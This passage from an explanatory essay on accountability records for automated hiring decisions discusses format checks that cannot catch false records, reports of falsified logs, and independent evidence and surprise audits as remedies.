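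Records can also be empty or false. Brandes made 164 faulty versions of three sample records and ran the standard format check on them. The check rejected all 51 versions that lacked a required section and accepted all the others, including those with blank answers. Stricter automatic checks caught the blanks, but no check limited to the record can distinguish a true account from a false one in the same form. Brandes cites a survey of 100 practitioners in which some described colleagues who had adjusted or falsified records kept for accountability.

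Checking the truth therefore requires evidence the company doesn't control. Dana could receive a copy of the log as the interview happens and add her own account. Unannounced testers could compare what the company recorded with what they experienced. Stewart recommends surprise audits for a related reason, since a company might make its system behave well in the test version and badly in real use.

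A record can be accurate even when the decision it describes is wrong. It might show that a recruiter read Dana's message, understood it, and refused her a telephone interview because he was busy. The record would not have prevented the refusal, but she could use it to prove what he did.
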